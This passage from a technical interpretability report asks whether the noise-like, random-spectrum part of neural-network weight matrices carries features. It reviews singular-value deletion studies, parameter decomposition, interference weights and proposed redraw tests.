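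The influential small singular values in the feed-forward matrices are outliers from the random spectrum. These matrices are not square, so their Marchenko–Pastur curve has a lower edge well above zero, and the influential values lie below it. Training had pushed them out of the random range, and their input directions overlapped strongly with the activations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the bulk itself carries features. The attention-output matrices, which stay closest to the random curve, were less sensitive to removal overall, and only a few of their singular values had a significant effect.

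Staats and colleagues also found that deleting the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it on a question-answering task hardly changed accuracy, but deleting them after fine-tuning sharply reduced it. The small singular values had therefore become important during fine-tuning, which again suggests that they carry learned content.

Dewage and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the bulk. Their threshold for outliers is probably too low, but any singular value below it would also be below a corrected threshold. In LLaMA-3-8B, they deleted about 219 randomly chosen singular values below the threshold from each 1,024 × 4,096 value matrix. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, about chance level, even though the value matrices have the fewest outliers of the four attention matrices. Deleting about 1,490 such singular values from each attention-output matrix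 reduced accuracy only to 60.6%.

As with Dewage and colleagues' LLaMA-2-7B result, either learned structure in the bulk or a random channel could explain the loss. The experiment can't separate the two because deleting a singular value removes learned and random content together. Dewage and colleagues also used only one random selection per test and recommend repeating each test with several.

The clearest example of a network that needs its random bulk comes from a smaller experiment by Staats and colleagues. They trained two image classifiers of the same shape, but froze the first two layers of one at their random starting values. The frozen network reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the fully trained one reached 53.5%. In those two layers of both networks, they then deleted the smallest singular values until 80% of the sum of all singular values was gone. In a random 512 × 512 layer,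 this leaves only about 50 of the 512 values. The frozen network's accuracy fell to chance, while the fully trained network still reached 50%. The later layers of the frozen network had learned to use features spread across the random bulk, whereas full training had concentrated what the network needed in a few directions with large singular values.

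## Interpretability methods that set random-looking weights aside

Listing every weight of a network would not explain how it works, so interpretability methods keep a small part of the weights and set the rest aside. This step can easily lose a random channel, because the channel has no strong directions and depends on a whole matrix. How much of the channel a method loses depends on how it chooses which weights to keep.

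### Spectral methods

Spectral methods keep the components of a weight matrix with the largest singular values. Dewage and colleagues split the singular values of the query, key, value and output matrices in 11 language models at the Marchenko–Pastur edge and treated the outliers as learned structure. To test the split, they deleted all 112,458 outliers from Mistral-7B. Its accuracy fell close to chance, from 81.4% to 25.6% on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), from 62.7% to 26.9% on MMLU, and from 82.3% to 50.8% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two possible answers. They also deleted 139,423 randomly chosen values below the edge from LLaMA-1-7B, which is three quarters of the number of outliers in that model. Its accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on HellaSwag and 6 points on MMLU.

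The contrast is less informative than it looks because Dewage and colleagues didn't run both deletions on the same model, and they matched the number of deleted values but not their size. In LLaMA-2-7B, the outliers account for 79% to 88% of the sum of squared entries, while the same number of values from below the edge accounts for about 7% to 11%. Their edge is also too low, as calculated earlier. In a purely random square matrix, the values it would wrongly class as outliers account for about 72% of the sum of squares, so deleting the "outliers" would delete most of a random channel too. Mistral-7B's collapse could mean that the model relies on learned directions, on random weights or on both, which is another reason to treat the split as a proxy, as Dewage and colleagues do.

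They also looked at individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero. These cluster in bands, such as the rows of a query matrix that belong to one attention head. Setting 883,337 of them to zero in LLaMA-3-8B's query matrices (0.16% of the entries) lowered MMLU accuracy from 66.0% to 48.8%. (The paper's table of entry counts gives much smaller numbers, which match the spectral outlier counts and were probably copied by mistake.) If the entries were normally distributed, only about 34,000 would be that large, so these matrices are not just Gaussian noise plus a few strong directions. This analysis would miss a random channel, which has no bands because the columns of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix typically differ in length by only about 1%.

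Other researchers try to read the strongest singular vectors, for example by scoring every word in the vocabulary against a vector and listing the words that score highest. A 2022 LessWrong post by Beren and Sid Black called these decompositions "highly interpretable" in its title. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, consider such early methods limited in interpretability. In a random channel, the singular vectors are unrelated to the feature directions, so each one mixes a little of every feature. If the matrix is a random rotation, the vectors are not even well defined, because all its singular values equal 1 and any set of perpendicular directions would do equally well. A researcher could therefore get only meaningless word lists from a matrix that passes on every feature perfectly.

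Some engineers use the same edge to compress networks. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* reports that one layer of AlexNet had only 10 or 11 of its 4,096 singular values above the edge. Both datasets used have ten classes, which fits the earlier finding that tasks with few possible outputs leave few outliers.

*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* starts by assuming that singular values below the edge probably come from noise. But deleting small singular values from vision transformers made the networks significantly worse, so the paper dropped that step. Its final procedure sets small entries of the weights and singular vectors to zero. This removed 30% to 50% of the parameters and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

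The assumption could fail because it treats the noise as an independent perturbation, but in a random channel the next layer's weights depend on the noise.

### Splitting weights into pieces the network rarely needs

Parameter decomposition looks for pieces that add up to the network's weights, where the network needs only a few of them on any one input. It doesn't assume that the important pieces of a matrix are strong or perpendicular.

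The first version was attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each piece was a full set of weights for the whole network. On each input, the method used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered, added up a fixed number of the most important ones, and trained them to reproduce the original output. It also penalized pieces that were not close to low rank. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three weaknesses of this method: every piece takes as much memory as the original network, researchers must guess in advance how many pieces an input needs, and gradients are often a poor guide to what a piece contributes.

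Their replacement splits each weight matrix into *rank-one subcomponents* of the form uvᵀ. Each one reads the activations along a direction v and writes the result along a direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which lets the method describe computations in superposition. A small auxiliary network predicts the *causal importance* g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (it can be removed) to 1 (it must be fully present). The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and trains the altered network to give the original output. An unimportant subcomponent can therefore be anywhere between absent and fully present, and the output has to stay the same for all these combinations. A penalty keeps the predicted importances low.

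Random trials rarely hit the most damaging combination of deletions, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary that searches for it. Applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and width 768, this version split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were important at each position in a text, or about nine per matrix.

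The subcomponents don't add up exactly to the original matrix W. The method calls the remainder Δ = W − (the sum of all subcomponents) and defines its causal importance as zero on every input. Training has to make this true, so it partly or wholly deletes Δ, as it does any other unimportant part. An extra penalty keeps Δ small, because Δ can have any rank and could contain complicated computations.

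Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of what could go wrong without random and adversarial deletions. Suppose someone invents a separate subcomponent for every training input, each built to give the right output on that input alone, and puts the difference between their sum and the real weights W into one last piece with importance zero. This decomposition adds up to W and reproduces every training output, but everything the network really does is in the piece labeled unimportant. The deletions rule it out because restoring part of that piece would interfere with the invented subcomponents.

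Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, ran into a milder form of this problem. They decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences about athletes, which leaves most of the subcomponents unused. They warn that training can then write new computations into the unused subcomponents instead of describing the original network. To discourage this, they tested random subsets of the decomposed layers rather than all of them at once.

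### What the model loses without the remainder

Bushnaq and colleagues removed Δ from the 67-million-parameter model and measured its loss on new text. They also expressed each loss as the share of pretraining compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What remains after removing Δ | Loss | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
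| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The second row shows that the model as a whole depends little on Δ. It doesn't show that the model would work without its noise-like weights, because those may not be in Δ. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of at most 24 × 768 = 18,432, so the 38,912 subcomponents are more than enough to reproduce them completely, including any noise. The penalty on Δ encourages this. The second row keeps all subcomponents at full strength, so it also keeps any noise they contain.

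The last two rows give more information about what the method discards. The loss is 2.94 with only the important subcomponents, 2.84 when the others return at about half strength on average, and 2.72 when they return in full. The "unimportant" subcomponents therefore matter collectively. A channel spread over many weak pieces would produce this pattern, but so would learned pieces that the importance predictor wrongly marked as unimportant. The predictor's published dimensions imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it describes.

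Removing many rare features can also raise the average loss only slightly. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 20,000, and the model's loss on those tokens rises by 2 without it. Removing 100 such features would raise the average loss by only 0.01, the difference between the first two rows. Improvements of this size take a lot of compute late in training, and the last 18% of the original model's compute lowered its loss by that same 0.01.

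### Writing a random channel as a sum over features

On paper, a random matrix can be rewritten as a list of pieces, one per feature, even though nothing in its entries suggests such a list. Suppose that the feature directions a_i and the reader directions b_i satisfy

a_1 b_1ᵀ + a_2 b_2ᵀ + … + a_m b_mᵀ = I

where I is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call two such sets of vectors *dual frames*. Multiplying both sides by W gives

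W = (W a_1) b_1ᵀ + (W a_2) b_2ᵀ + … + (W a_m) b_mᵀ

Each term is a rank-one subcomponent that reads feature i with b_i and writes it along W a_i, where the random matrix sends it.

For example, the two features from the start of the report, a_1 = (1, 0) and a_2 = (0.6, 0.8), have exact readers b_1 = (1, −0.75) and b_2 = (0, 1.25), and the condition holds. An arbitrary matrix W with rows (0.3, −1.1) and (0.8, 0.5) sends a_1 to (0.3, 0.8) and a_2 to (−0.7, 0.88). The first term has rows (0.3, −0.225) and (0.8, −0.6), the second has rows (0, −0.875) and (0, 1.1), and they add up to W. If only the first feature is active, the second term outputs exactly zero and we can delete it.

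The same decomposition works for any number of features up to the width d, if their directions are linearly independent. With fewer features than dimensions, the terms add up to W on the activations that occur, and the remainder acts only on directions outside the span of those activations. A random matrix of width 4,096 that carries 3,000 features, 50 of them active at a time, needs only 50 subcomponents per input. A parameter decomposition could in principle find these subcomponents, whereas a spectral method would detect only the bulk of the spectrum.

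When there are more features than dimensions, the formula still holds but the description is no longer sparse. In the first equation, the diagonal entries of the identity matrix sum to d, and those of each term a_i b_iᵀ sum to ⟨b_i, a_i⟩, the strength with which the reader picks up its own feature. These strengths therefore sum to d. If all m strengths are equal, each is d/m, or about 0.004 in the reference example. Keeping only the subcomponents of the fifty active features would then preserve about 0.4% of each feature's value. The rest of the signal comes from the small responses of nearly a million subcomponents whose features are absent.

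Three feature directions at 120 degrees in a plane are a small example of this. The subcomponents are (2/3)(W a_i) a_iᵀ. When only the first feature is active, its own subcomponent supplies two thirds of the output, and the subcomponents of the two inactive features supply the remaining third.

We could instead give every subcomponent full strength by setting b_i = a_i. With random directions, though, the million terms of the reference example would add up to about 244 W, so the remainder would have to be about −243 W. The penalty on Δ and the partial deletions both exclude this. We can always write W exactly with d subcomponents, but nearly all of them would be active on every input. For one matrix in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, that could mean as many as 768 active subcomponents per position, when the average was about nine.

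This method would not yield a short description of a random channel that carries more features than it has dimensions. If the network relied heavily on the channel, the decomposition would need many active subcomponents and would incur a large penalty. If the channel carried many rare features that barely affect the average loss, the penalty would favor marking it as unimportant.

One of Christensen and Smith's experiments fits this analysis. They trained a two-layer attention model to find an earlier marker in a sequence and predict the token after it, which could be any of 128. The second layer's value matrix has to carry that token's identity to the end of the sequence. Their decomposition described the matrix with 11 subcomponents, about five of them active at a time. A decomposition by feature would have had 128 subcomponents, with one active at a time. They suggest that a single direction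 could not distinguish the 128 possibilities.

In models where idle circuits share weights with active ones, each idle circuit contributes a small error of random sign. With 10,000 errors of size δ, the total is typically about 100δ, but an adversary that deletes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones can raise it to about 5,000δ. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want this to count against a decomposition, so when they evaluate one they make the adversary use the same deletions for every input in a batch. Even so, the divergence between the outputs of their decomposed model and the original rose from 0.83 after 20 adversary steps to 40 after 320. They do not know how much robustness is enough, and they concede that the idle circuits are somewhat involved in computing the output.

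### Fitting only what the matrix does on data

Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that cause these difficulties. Their subcomponents don't have to add up to W or survive arbitrary deletions. Each is active exactly when a corresponding feature of a sparse autoencoder is active, and the active ones only have to reproduce the matrix's output on real activations.

This removes the limit on strengths, so every feature can have a subcomponent (W a_i) a_iᵀ at full strength. In the reference example, if the switches pick exactly the fifty active features, their subcomponents reproduce Wx with an error of about 11% of its length, or 1.2% of its squared length. Subtracting one subcomponent from W removes its feature from the output completely and disturbs any other feature by only about 1/64 of its value. The subcomponents give a random channel a short description even with a million features,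 but they no longer add up to W.

Cao and colleagues gave a language model text examples that activate one subcomponent, plus one example from another subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, the test model succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20% with the adversarial one. For one matrix in Qwen-3-8B, the figures were 57% and 22%. With the new method, edits to the Qwen matrix affected the intended feature 6.7 times as selectively as random edits, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. But this comparison decomposed only one matrix per model, whereas the adversarial method had been developed on all the layers of a small model.

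Good scores of this kind would not show that the matrix had learned anything. If the incoming activations contain readable features, the method should find readable subcomponents even when W is an untrained random matrix, because W passes the features on. The remedy is to run the method on a copy of the network with random weights in that matrix, as with sparse autoencoders, which have the same problem on random networks. The method also drops any feature that its list of subcomponents doesn't cover. Cao and colleagues used 36,864 subcomponents for the Qwen matrix, with about 32 active per token, so in a channel with a million features most of the rare ones would be missing.

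### Interference weights

Another group of researchers wants to filter out noise of a different kind. Suppose we know the feature directions before a matrix W and the readers b′_j after it. We can then compute the strength with which feature i affects the reading of feature j:

U_ji = ⟨b′_j, W a_i⟩

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such numbers virtual weights. Some reflect connections that help the network. Others, called *interference weights*, are nonzero only because directions in superposition overlap. The paper describes these as real connections that don't make sense, because they worsen the loss or at least don't improve it.

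They demonstrated this in a small network that compresses 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. The network should connect each feature only to itself, but because the features overlap in the 20 numbers, it also has interference weights that weakly connect each feature to the others. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

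Noise in U is different from noise in W. When W is a purely random matrix of width 4,096, the feature directions are random, and the readers are the matched ones, b′_j = W a_j, the diagonal entries of U are about 1 because each feature reaches its own reader. The other entries have random signs and a typical size of about 0.022. In the reference example, U has a million entries near 1 and almost a trillion small ones.

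Setting the small entries of U to zero leaves a correct description, in which each feature passes to its own reader. Setting W to zero because it looks random removes the diagonal entries of U along with the small ones, so every feature is lost. Each diagonal entry sums contributions from all 16.8 million entries of W, so it can't be seen in any individual weight. Filtering U changes only the researcher's description. The filtered matrix has rank 1,000,000, so no layer of width 4,096 could implement it.

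Filtering can be harder than in this example, where the useful weights are 45 times the size of a typical interference weight. In a second toy model, Olah and colleagues put 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the network to apply a sparse random matrix instead of passing each feature to itself. The useful weights varied in size and overlapped in size with the interference, so dropping the small weights would have dropped some useful ones too. A more principled rule is to delete one virtual weight at a time and see how the loss changes. This takes far too much compute for large models, since the reference example has about 60,000 virtual weights for every entry of W. Olah and colleagues therefore tested substitutes that take less compute, such as a weight's average effect or how often it has an effect.

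Rare features are a problem for the loss rule as well. In their comparison, Olah and colleagues counted a virtual weight as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. That threshold suits toy features that are active on a large share of inputs. But if a feature with value 1 is active on one input in 20,000 and the loss is the squared error, deleting its only useful weight raises the loss by just 0.00005, so the rule would class the weight as interference.

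Whether to filter also depends on the question being studied, because interference weights affect the output. As calculated earlier, fifty badly chosen features can produce a reading of 3.2 for an absent one. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore these weights for the most part, but they are not fully convinced, and they ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary and low-confidence.

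### Removing and redrawing the random part

Researchers have to intervene on a network's noise-like weights to find out whether the network uses them. Let S be the learned pieces of a matrix W, identified with a properly placed edge, and let R = W − S be the rest. Deleting R shows only whether it matters at all, while replacing it with new random numbers that have the same statistics shows whether its particular values matter. If the initial weights R₀ are available, researchers can also replace R with cR₀, the part of it that remains from initialization, where the number c is chosen to make cR₀ as close to R as possible.

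| Role of R | Delete R | Redraw R | Keep only cR₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Only its overall size matters | Harm | No harm | Little harm if rescaled |
| Random channel from initialization | Harm | Harm | Little harm |
| Learned structure spread through the bulk | Harm | Harm | Harm |

The second row can occur because many networks rescale each layer's activations to a standard length. Deleting R then changes the scale of everything else, even if no later layer reads any feature from it.

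The last column is needed because deletion and redrawing give the same result for a random channel and for learned structure. Retraining the next layer after the redraw would not distinguish them either. A trained linear map placed after an invertible square matrix can rebuild any other matrix, so it could restore learned structure as well as a random channel. Even in the last column, which uses the initial weights, a random channel will look like learned structure if random updates have gradually replaced the starting values. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test by resetting whole layers to their starting values, but they used small image classifiers and reset the learned part too.

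The redraw also has to match the right statistics. Gaussian numbers with the same variance would remove the large individual weights that Dewage and colleagues found. Shuffling the entries of R keeps those weights but scatters the bands they form, and drawing new singular vectors keeps the singular values exactly. A difference in results between these versions would be informative. Dewage and colleagues recommend shuffled and randomly initialized controls for their analysis of individual weights but have not run them. Several draws of each kind would show how much the result depends on chance.

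Single features allow a sharper test. To stop feature i from passing through the noise-like part while leaving its learned route intact, researchers can replace W with

W − (R a_i) a_iᵀ

If a_i has length 1, the new matrix sends it to W a_i − R a_i = S a_i, the output of the learned part alone. Another feature with a random direction changes by only about 1/64 of its value. If the network's behavior changes on inputs where feature i is active, the network was using R to carry that feature. Replacing W with W − (S a_i) a_iᵀ tests the learned part in the same way.

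The test has to include rare features, since a random channel is most likely to carry those. Ordinary evaluation text contains too few examples of them. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their adversary on a batch of 65,536 tokens, in which a feature active on one token in 20,000 would appear about three times. To collect 1,000 examples, researchers would have to search some 20 million tokens or write texts that contain the feature. They could then compare the loss on only those tokens before and after the edit.
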